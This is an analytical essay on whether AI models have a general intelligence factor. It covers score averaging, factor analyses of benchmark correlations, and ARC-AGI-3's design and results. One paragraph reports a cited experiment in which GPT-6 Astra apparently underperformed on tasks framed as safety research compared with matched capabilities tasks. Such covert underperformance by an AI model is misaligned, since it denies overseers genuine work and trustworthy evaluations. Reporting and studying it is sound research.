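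Breadth also seems to reduce performance less than they feared, at least for work on a computer. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games designed by Chollet's foundation. The same model also writes software and operates a web browser. These results are not evidence about physical tasks such as doing laundry.

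### Weights and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that generality has no single scale, even if it is a matter of degree. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. To turn this into a number, you would have to divide cognition into types of task, weight each type, and combine the scores. They think any way of doing this is arbitrary, because if one scheme gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

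Eyesight, for example, requires extremely complex processing to work out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room, but it isn't obvious that this ability should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles. A measure of general intelligence that leaves it out misses a large part of most people's cognition, but including it means choosing how much weight to give it, and no fact determines what that weight should be.

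Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning that it will combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. For instance, someone can alter a picture in ways people don't notice but that make an image classifier mislabel it. If intelligence were one quantity, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would put the classifier far below us. They think it only reveals a blind spot, like those that optical illusions reveal in people. They are equally critical of AI enthusiasts and, like Legg and Hutter, don't accept a machine's high IQ score as evidence of broad ability.

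The argument about weights is convincing, but it matters only when each system is better than the other at something. If one system does at least as well as another on every ability and better on some, any weighted average with positive weights will rank it higher. GPT-5 has this advantage over GPT-4 on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, although a finer list might include an ability on which GPT-5 is worse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this limit on the argument when they say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak.

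### Three averages of the same scores

Even after choosing the weights, a tester has to choose an average. Suppose that a system scores 100, 100 and 10 in three equally important domains. Its arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are

$$\frac{100+100+10}{3}=70, \qquad \sqrt[3]{100\times100\times10}\approx 46, \qquad \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{10}}=25$$

A second system that scores 60 in every domain has a mean of 60 on all three formulas. The first system ranks above it on the arithmetic mean and below it on the other two, so the ranking depends on the choice of formula.

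Fourati applied these averages to the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. All three belong to one family:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, and $n$ is the number of domains. $M_p$ is the arithmetic mean when $p=1$, the harmonic mean when $p=-1$, and the geometric mean in the limit as $p$ approaches 0. The lower $p$ is, the less a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Fourati's coherence score is the average of $M_p$ over $p$ from −1 to 1.

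| | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's score drops from 58% (Fourati's figure, one percentage point above the published total) to 24% on the same answers. Most of the drop comes from one domain, long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on the size of that number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for storage, the geometric mean of its ten scores would have been about 39%.

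Fourati also simulates a model that scores 30% for storage but is otherwise identical to GPT-5. By the same formula, its coherence score would be about 54%, more than double GPT-5's, while its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher. Calling this model twice as intelligent would be a mistake.

Fourati penalises weak domains on the grounds that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can hold back the whole system. That's true of some jobs. An assistant that looks after a client for a year has to remember the client, and excellent mathematics won't make up for a poor memory. But a mathematician who wants a proof by this evening may not care whether the model remembers it next week. The best way to average the scores therefore depends on what the system is for.

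Fourati also supports the 24% figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on tests with different questions and scoring rules need not match. Fourati accepts that no single number, including the coherence score, can fully capture general intelligence.

### Generality without intelligence

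If it's so hard to say what an intelligence score measures, perhaps researchers should measure something else. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, identify three assumptions behind the use of intelligence as a yardstick for language models:

- Generality: a good system performs well on a wide range of tasks.
- Stability: there is a fixed set of tasks worth mastering, and it will stay representative.
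- Realism: intelligence is a real property of the system, and it explains why the system succeeds.

They keep only generality. They reject stability because models soon master any fixed set of tests or learn tricks that work only there. They reject realism because scientists have never agreed on what the property is, and because positing it adds nothing to the record of which tasks a model can do. Generality, by contrast, needs only a model's score $f_M(t)$ on each task $t$ and a probability distribution $Q$ over tasks. It is the expected score on a task drawn from $Q$:

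$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

To show that generality doesn't depend on the other two assumptions, they imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence", a list of numbers inside the robot that determines how well it plays each sport, and fails because no finite list can determine that.

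The second engineer's failure is a fair warning about fixed benchmarks, but the third engineer should have succeeded, because a list of three numbers, one for the robot's skill at each sport, determines how well it plays all of them. A thought experiment can't show whether a much shorter list, ideally a single number, would be enough, which is the question that matters.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average score isn't enough. Suppose tasks come in ten levels of difficulty, and one model solves levels 1 to 5 while another solves levels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Both score 50%, but only the first is predictable. They therefore add a second measure of generality, which is higher the more closely a model's successes cluster on the difficulty scale. On this measure the first model is twice as general as the second. But a model that solves all ten levels scores as less general than either, because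 its successes are spread more widely, so the measure can't measure breadth on its own.

A more basic difficulty with $Q$ is deciding what it should represent. Dhar and colleagues ask testers to use a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but a sample has to be representative of something. Which model is the most general may depend on whether $Q$ contains mostly programming tasks or mostly conversation. The probabilities in $Q$ are therefore still the arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel complained about. A hospital could reasonably base $Q$ on the work its staff do, but the result would measure a model's usefulness to the hospital rather than its generality.

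Dropping realism also removes a reason to expect a model to succeed on tasks quite different from those it has learned. An extension of a result from learning theory implies that, when a model learns from $n$ tasks instead of one, the bound on the gap between its measured and true error shrinks by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$. With a hundred tasks, the bound is about ten times tighter. But this applies only to new tasks from the same distribution. Someone who believes that a real ability lies behind the scores has a reason to expect success beyond that distribution, and may turn out to be right.

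### Uneven abilities in 2026

AI has recently done best in mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in the subject, and that its model needed an average of about three hours of computing per question. AI has also progressed outside mathematics. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, GPT-6 Astra needed no more moves than people did, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, although the benchmark's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

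Judging research proposals has gone much less well. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

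The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were then among the best models at long practical tasks. Even Fable 5 did only slightly better than guessing, and with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. On another set of 74 pairs, in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time.

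Researchers have tested research judgement in other ways, with mixed results:

- *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems against 24 human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results, while a coding agent does the programming. The best expert attempt on each task sets the bar.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses that put AI above a human expert baseline in experimental research taste. In their own test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.
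- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the researchers on broad directions and fell far short on concrete approaches.

Models seem better at designing studies than at choosing questions in one comparison, and better at broad directions than at details in another. The scoring may explain part of this conflict. *TasteVal* scores experiments on whether they work, whereas *IdeaTaste* and *TASTE* score agreement with researchers, who might be wrong. These tests of research taste may not all measure the same construct, in Cronbach and Meehl's terms.

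Poor performance on *TASTE* may also understate what the models can do. One online commenter worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that the models had done little reasoning and had no web search. Training could also help. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the best ready-made reward models (models trained to score other models' output) were near chance at predicting which research ideas scientists would prefer. A fairly small model trained on scientists' own ratings was right 62 to 69% of the time, more often than scientists agreed with one another.

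Some low scores may reflect a lack of effort. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, cites an OpenAI experiment in which Astra met about 16% of the grading criteria on coding tasks presented as work on AI capabilities, but about 10% on matched tasks presented as safety research. Such underperformance can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's near-chance result on *TASTE*, because OpenAI found no such gap in that model.

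Still, bad tests probably don't explain all the unevenness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the later GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wants. That's one blogger's judgement, but it fits the pattern Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted.

### What unevenness rules out

Even extreme unevenness is compatible with a general factor. Imagine four AI systems that take a mathematics test and a test of research judgement, both scored out of 100:

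| System | Mathematics | Judgement | Judgement, in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 45 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 95 | 40 | 10 |

With the first set of judgement scores, system D is very uneven, scoring 95 in mathematics and 40 in judgement. Yet the two tests correlate perfectly across the four systems, so a single number for each system would predict both of its scores. With the reversed scores, the correlation is −1, so systems that are better at mathematics are worse at judgement, and no general factor could raise both. Looking at system D alone, you couldn't tell the two cases apart, because it is much better at mathematics in both.

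Unevenness shows that a system with a high total score need not be good at everything. If the pattern of strengths also changes from one system to the next, no single number can predict all the scores. But that is also true of people, who have a general factor even though some brilliant mathematicians have poor judgement. To show that there is no general factor, and not just that it predicts imperfectly, critics would need to find abilities that are unrelated across systems, or that get worse as others improve.

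The near-chance scores on *TASTE* don't show that it measures something separate from general intelligence, even though models had improved at so much else. When nearly all models score close to chance, the differences between their scores are mostly luck, so they correlate little with scores on other tests. Seven-year-olds' scores on a multiple-choice calculus test would probably have almost no correlation with their reading, but that wouldn't mean calculus has nothing to do with intelligence. A useful test of the general factor needs many systems, and tasks on which some do well and others badly.

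## What it shows that benchmark scores rise and fall together

Researchers have now run tests of this kind on samples of 19 to 4,395 language models. Scores on different benchmarks nearly always correlate positively, and usually more strongly than people's scores on different mental tests. Researchers disagree about whether a general ability explains these correlations, which could also arise in several other ways, some of which apply only to AI.

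### From a table of scores to a factor

Suppose four models take three benchmarks. The scores are invented, and the last column shows each model's general score, calculated with the method below.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Law | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 30 | 55 | −1.3 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 20 | 45 | −1.8 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 50 | 65 | 1.3 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 1.8 |

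The method is principal component analysis:

1. Rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise mathematics would count for too much, because its scores are the most spread out.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. Here mathematics and coding correlate at 0.6, and law correlates with each of them at 0.8.
3. Look for the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The best weights are 0.56 for mathematics, 0.56 for coding and 0.61 for law. Law gets the largest weight because it correlates best with the other two.
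4. Divide the variance of that sum, which is 2.47, by the total variance of the three rescaled benchmarks, which is 3. The first component accounts for 82% of the variance.

Each benchmark's correlation with the general score is its loading. The loadings here are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.96.

If all the benchmarks correlate equally, there is a shortcut. With $K$ benchmarks that all correlate at $r$, where $r$ is not negative, the first component's share is

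$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 67% with three benchmarks but only 54% with twelve, so percentages from batteries of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

Even a table of random numbers has a first component, and in a small table it can be large. Researchers therefore test components with parallel analysis. In one version, they shuffle each column separately, which destroys any real correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in 95% of the shuffled tables.

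Many studies use factor analysis instead of principal component analysis. Factor analysis excludes the variance specific to each benchmark, such as that caused by an odd answer format, and describes only the variance that the benchmarks share. A factor can therefore account for 72% of the shared variance but much less of the total.

### What the studies found

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Many were near-copies of one another, so the researchers removed models with similar scores or names, which left 591. They scored each model on twelve tests, grouped under four of the broad abilities that psychologists recognise in people: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

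All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac named it "artificial general ability" because "ability" left open whether the models have intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise picked up from training. Krakauer instead reports the name as "Artificial General Achievement".

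The four-ability model used for humans didn't fit. It produced negative variances, which are impossible. The model that did fit had the general factor plus one narrower factor for reading and knowledge. The tests were also rather alike. None involved spatial reasoning, and three groups of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so some of the general factor's strength probably comes from repeating similar questions. Ilić and Gignac accept this, but point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

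Two later studies used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all its tests itself under the same conditions. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. They took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

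*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 version of the leaderboard that included four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. Only 96 configurations (models at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and the work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Mean correlation | Share of the general factor |
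|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | not reported | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 90% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% of total variance |

The five studies are not fully independent, because two used Artificial Analysis and two used versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard. Still, the samples range from small open models to the best commercial ones, and the pattern holds in all of them.

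Studies differ more on how many further factors exist. Parallel analysis kept one factor in Zhu's data and five in Kearns's. Zhu also cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that used more lenient rules and found eight. When Zhu withheld each work benchmark in turn and predicted it from the others, three factors did slightly better than a plain average, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. Three factors did better with linear methods, which fitted best, but the plain average did better with methods based on decision trees. A single number seems to capture most of the differences between models, but probably not all.

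### Whether the general factor is fading

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. The main analysis covers 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, and its first component accounts for 90% of the variance. Krakauer also sorted models into four groups by release date and analysed each group separately, using four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

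| Release dates | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that AI companies all followed the same recipe until early 2024, training ever larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. For example, some built models that reason at length before answering, and these did especially well at hard mathematics and science.

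The groups are far too small to establish this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third group, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more. The last group has only four models, so chance could easily produce its 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be applied to that group and that its apparent second factor is only suggestive. In all seven analyses where the test was possible, the first component passed and the second didn't.

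The first component's share of the variance could also fall without any specialisation. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of a model's general ability and something specific to the benchmark. If general ability has nine times the variance of the specific part, the benchmarks correlate at 0.9, and the first of four components accounts for 92.5% of the variance. In a group of models that are closer together in general ability, so that the two variances are equal, the correlations are 0.5 and the share is 62.5%. The two groups differ only in how widely their general ability is spread. Later models were approaching the top of several of these benchmarks, which would squeeze their scores together in the same way.

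On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the earlier of the two middle groups to 77% in the later one, with seven models in each. Krakauer considers this fall real because the models within a group came out only months apart. But the earlier group covers thirteen months and the later one about six, so general progress could have inflated the earlier figure more.

Krakauer also claims to have found trade-offs beneath the general factor. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Most of this follows from the subtraction. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so subtracting the component is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. If the remainders of the five benchmarks vary equally, their mean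 correlation has to be −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive (competition mathematics with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming) might mean something, but negative correlations alone don't show that models gain one skill at the expense of another.

### Correlations without a common cause

Even a strong and stable general factor wouldn't show what produces it. Thomson argued that overlapping sets of unrelated processes can produce one, and his argument also works when the overlap is random.

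Suppose that the mind has 100 elements, that people differ on each one independently, and that the elements all vary equally. A test draws 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 50. Two such tests will share 25 elements on average, so their expected correlation is

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{50 \times 50}} = 0.5$$

With five tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60% of the variance, about the top of the usual range for people. But there is no general ability in this example. The chance that all five tests use a given element is 1 in 32, so only about three of the 100 elements affect every test, and those three contribute little to most tests.

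Suppose instead that one real general ability accounts for half the variance of each test, and the rest is specific to that test. All the correlations are again 0.5, and the first component again accounts for 60% of the total variance. Since the two theories give the same table of correlations, no analysis of the table can tell them apart, however many people take the tests.

Thomson's theory can also fit the higher correlations among AI models. If each test draws a fraction $p$ of the elements, the expected correlation is $p$, so a correlation of 0.73 requires each benchmark to use 73 out of every 100 elements. That could be true, since most text benchmarks require a model to parse English, recall facts, keep track of a question and answer in the right format. But the theory can fit any positive correlation, so fitting this one is only weak evidence for it.

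On Thomson's view, the sum of the five test scores would still be a useful index, because it would correlate at about 0.91 with a person's total over all 100 elements.

Two newer theories also explain correlated abilities without a common cause. In mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child with a good vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading improves vocabulary. Suppose two abilities have independent potentials, and each ends up at its own potential plus half the final level of the other. The final abilities then correlate at 0.8. Something similar might happen in a language model if learning to program improved its logic and learning logic improved its programming.

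Process overlap theory is Kovacs and Conway's explanation of human test scores. Like Thomson, they think different tests use some of the same processes. But a few processes, such as controlling attention, are needed for many tests, and a weakness in one of these acts as a bottleneck. Someone who can't keep a long question in mind will get it wrong whether it is about words or shapes, and a large vocabulary won't compensate. In Thomson's version, a strong element can make up for a weak one.

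### Size, date and other things that models share

Developers change AI models from one year to the next to improve their benchmark scores, and this creates several ways for the scores to rise together that don't usually arise when people take intelligence tests.

Release date is the easiest to see. Suppose four models from 2023 take tests of law and coding and score (30, 30), (30, 50), (50, 30) and (50, 50). Four from 2025 score (70, 70), (70, 90), (90, 70) and (90, 90). Within each year the correlation is zero, since the models with higher law scores do no better at coding on average. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.8.

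Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove the effect of progress over time by predicting each benchmark score from the release date and analysing what was left over. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. In Zhu's data, with three factors extracted, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was so small that the true change could be between a 33-point fall and a 5-point rise. Parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor in both cases, so progress over time probably explains some of the general factor but not all of it.

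Another candidate is model size, usually measured by the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count correlated at 0.54 with their general factor. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters, and improvement was more gradual above that.

It isn't clear, however, that researchers should subtract size or date. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words, so comparing children of the same age rightly removes the correlation. But among people who lift weights, those who train more can both squat and press more. Comparing people with equal training would weaken the correlation between the two lifts by removing real differences in strength. Similarly, if larger models score higher because size gives them more general ability, subtracting size removes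 some of the differences in that ability. Zhu likewise argues that newer models really are better, so adjusting for date removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing.

Other shared influences are harder to measure:

- **Training data.** Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text from the internet. Krakauer suggests that correlations due to the shared text would be closer to a statistical pattern, while correlations due to a shared way of making inferences would be closer to a real general ability.
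- **Known benchmarks.** AI companies know which benchmarks their customers look at and work to improve on all of them. A company with more money and staff can do this for mathematics, coding and law at once, even if the three have nothing to do with one another inside the model. The common cause would then be the company's budget.
- **Family resemblance.** Many public models are lightly modified copies of the same original, so 591 models supply less evidence than 591 unrelated people would. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names, but two descendants of one model can have quite different names.

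The last of these does not necessarily inflate the general factor. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the factor's share of the shared variance rose from 74.5% to 90%.

### Kearns's attempt to separate size from ability

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size, and built the structured capabilities model to test this. He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them.

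An ordinary factor model assumes that

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a list of a model's 19 scores, $f$ is a shorter list of its abilities, $L$ contains the loadings that connect each ability to each score, and $e$ is error. Kearns made two changes. First, he let each ability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters $n$:

$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

Here $w$ sets how much each ability grows with size, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of that ability that size doesn't explain. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability, so ability is not the same thing as size.

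Second, he rescaled the scores, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right and no model can score above 100%. For a puzzle with a probability $c$ of a correct guess, he replaced the score $x$ with a quantity based on

$$\log\frac{x - c}{1 - x}$$

On a two-answer puzzle, this makes a rise from 90% to 95% count twice as much as a rise from 72.5% to 77.5%.

He extracted five factors each time. The largest ones had these shares of the shared variance:

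| | Original scores, without size | Rescaled scores, without size | Rescaled scores, with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest factor | 72% | 41% | 41% |
| Second factor | 16% | 37% | 36% |
| Third factor | at most 12% | 14% | 14% |

Kearns compares the first column with the last and concludes that the dominant factor was illusory, a stand-in for size. But the middle column has almost the same split as the last, and size plays no part in it, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Rescaling doesn't always have this effect. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to different benchmarks, the first factor's share rose to 92%.

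A more direct check by Kearns also counts against his conclusion. He fitted curves to predict each score from model size alone, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size can't be all that the puzzles have in common, at least if his curves describe its effect properly.

The three large factors may not be separate abilities. All three increase with model size, so they probably correlate with one another, and a general factor could sit above them as it does in the standard hierarchy of human abilities. The third factor involves puzzles with many steps and appears mainly in the largest models. Kearns treats it as a distinct capability that emerges at that scale. A single ability could produce much the same pattern, because hard puzzles would distinguish between strong models but not between weak ones, which would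 all be guessing.

Including size did improve the fit of Kearns's model on two standard measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, though not on the simpler measures of fit. The model also predicted withheld puzzles with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but chance could easily have produced the difference. His results are good evidence that size affects scores broadly, but weak evidence against a general ability.

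### What would favour a common cause

More correlations of the same kind won't settle the matter. Akbay argues in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that human intelligence testing got stuck because psychologists refined their definitions, tests and theories mainly against one another, with no benchmark independent of tests. Akbay calls this "degenerate bootstrapping", contrasts it with the progress of the thermometer, and thinks intelligence research can escape it by connecting tests to other things, such as experiments on cognitive processes.

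AI researchers could easily repeat the mistake. Haznitrama and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks overlap too much, and offer three tests adapted from neuropsychology as a remedy. They then cite as support for the new tests a correlation of 0.86 between the average score on them and the average score on eleven existing benchmarks. If existing benchmarks are a poor guide to basic cognitive abilities, agreement with them is weak evidence that the new tests are a better one.

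A better study of correlations would compare models of similar size and date, trained on different data, using varied tests that no developer had seen. If the scores still correlated strongly, the explanations peculiar to AI would look much weaker. If some ability were unrelated to the rest, that would be strong evidence against a single general ability. Haznitrama and colleagues may have found such an ability. In their study, scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. But they tested only ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.57 to 0.68.

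Even a perfect study of this kind could not rule out Thomson's theory. To test it against a general ability, researchers would have to change something in a model and measure how much each score moves. If three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on a general ability, a change that raises only that ability, by half a standard deviation, should raise the scores by 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 standard deviations. The proportions should be the same whether the improvement came from a larger network, better data or more time to reason. On Thomson's theory, different changes would strengthen different elements, so the proportions would vary.

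Researchers running this test would have to try narrow changes as well, because a change that improved a random tenth of Thomson's elements would raise every score a little and so look general. For example, they could train one copy of a model only on geometry and another only on contract law, then test both on programming and chess. If both kinds of training raised every score, and in the same proportions, that would favour a common cause. So would finding a shared internal mechanism and showing that damage to it lowers all the scores in proportion to their loadings.

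Mutualism makes a different prediction, about when the correlations appear. If abilities correlate because they help one another to grow, the correlations should start near zero and strengthen during training. If the correlations come from a single underlying ability, they should appear as soon as models can do the tasks. Training, unlike childhood, can be repeated, and developers often save copies of a model along the way. Someone could therefore train a few dozen small models on different data, test the saved copies from each stage, and see whether the correlations grow.

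## Whether intelligence tests predict performance on new tasks and real work

Correlations between benchmarks show only that models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Psychologists take IQ scores seriously largely because they also predict outcomes outside the test. AI benchmarks need the same kind of evidence. A model that does well on one set of puzzles should also do well on unfamiliar kinds of puzzles, and eventually on paid work.

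ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is probably the most careful attempt to test performance on new tasks. François Chollet's foundation built it around his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning skills. The best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% between March and September 2026, and people disagree about how much of the rise is due to greater intelligence.

### The games and the scoring rule

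Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 harder games private. It tests commercial models on half of these and reserves the other half for its annual competition.

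To check that the games were fair, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the foundation means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. Six or more people solved many of the games, but a typical person might not solve them all, because a game could qualify even if eight of the ten people failed to finish it.

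The score depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the AI takes $a$ moves, its score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. When people need 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Without the squaring, the first AI would get 50%, which the designers thought too generous for such inefficient play. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, and a system can't get full marks for a game without completing every level.

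The foundation defines the human baseline as a median in both its April paper and its September post, though some coverage of the launch described it differently. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the middle one (the slower of the middle two if the number of people is even). People who never completed the level don't count, which makes "human-level" a higher standard here than the phrase suggests. Suppose three people out of ten finish a hard level, in 30, 50 and 90 moves. The baseline is 50, and an AI that matches it has done better than eight of the ten people who tried.

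Because of the squaring, a score is not the share of games solved. A system could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on levels worth 62.7% of the marks and completing none of the others.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the benchmark came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A system could get 0.5% by completing only the first level of one in every thirteen games at human speed. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September ARC Prize published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, each from a different harness.

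The higher score is possible only with almost no failures, since missing the last level of a single five-level game, out of 55 games in the test, would have pulled the total below 99.5%. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra also beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, and used about half as many moves on average. The total doesn't show this because scores are capped, so a system that only just matched people on every level would also get 100%.

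The records of play suggest that Astra worked out the rules of the games rather than stumbling on solutions. It kept notes in a compact algebra of its own. In one game, it listed the lengths of several sliding parts, then planned to extend one part to length 3, retract another to 2, and then shorten the first to 1. The designers had expected people to stay more efficient than models. They now describe a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which a model that understands how a game works plays it about as efficiently as people do.

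People are still much cheaper than Astra. The foundation paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 a game.

### The model or the system around it

These are Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons before it moves:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
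|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. A person playing an unfamiliar game would probably play worse if, after every move, they forgot every thought they hadn't written down, but that wouldn't mean they had become bad at reasoning.

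The Standard harness therefore seems to measure largely how well a model takes notes. The effort setting barely mattered when Astra kept its reasoning between turns, but without it the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra even did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which it can reread on the next turn.

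The right score depends on the comparison. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that interface. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the participants in San Francisco could remember their own thoughts.

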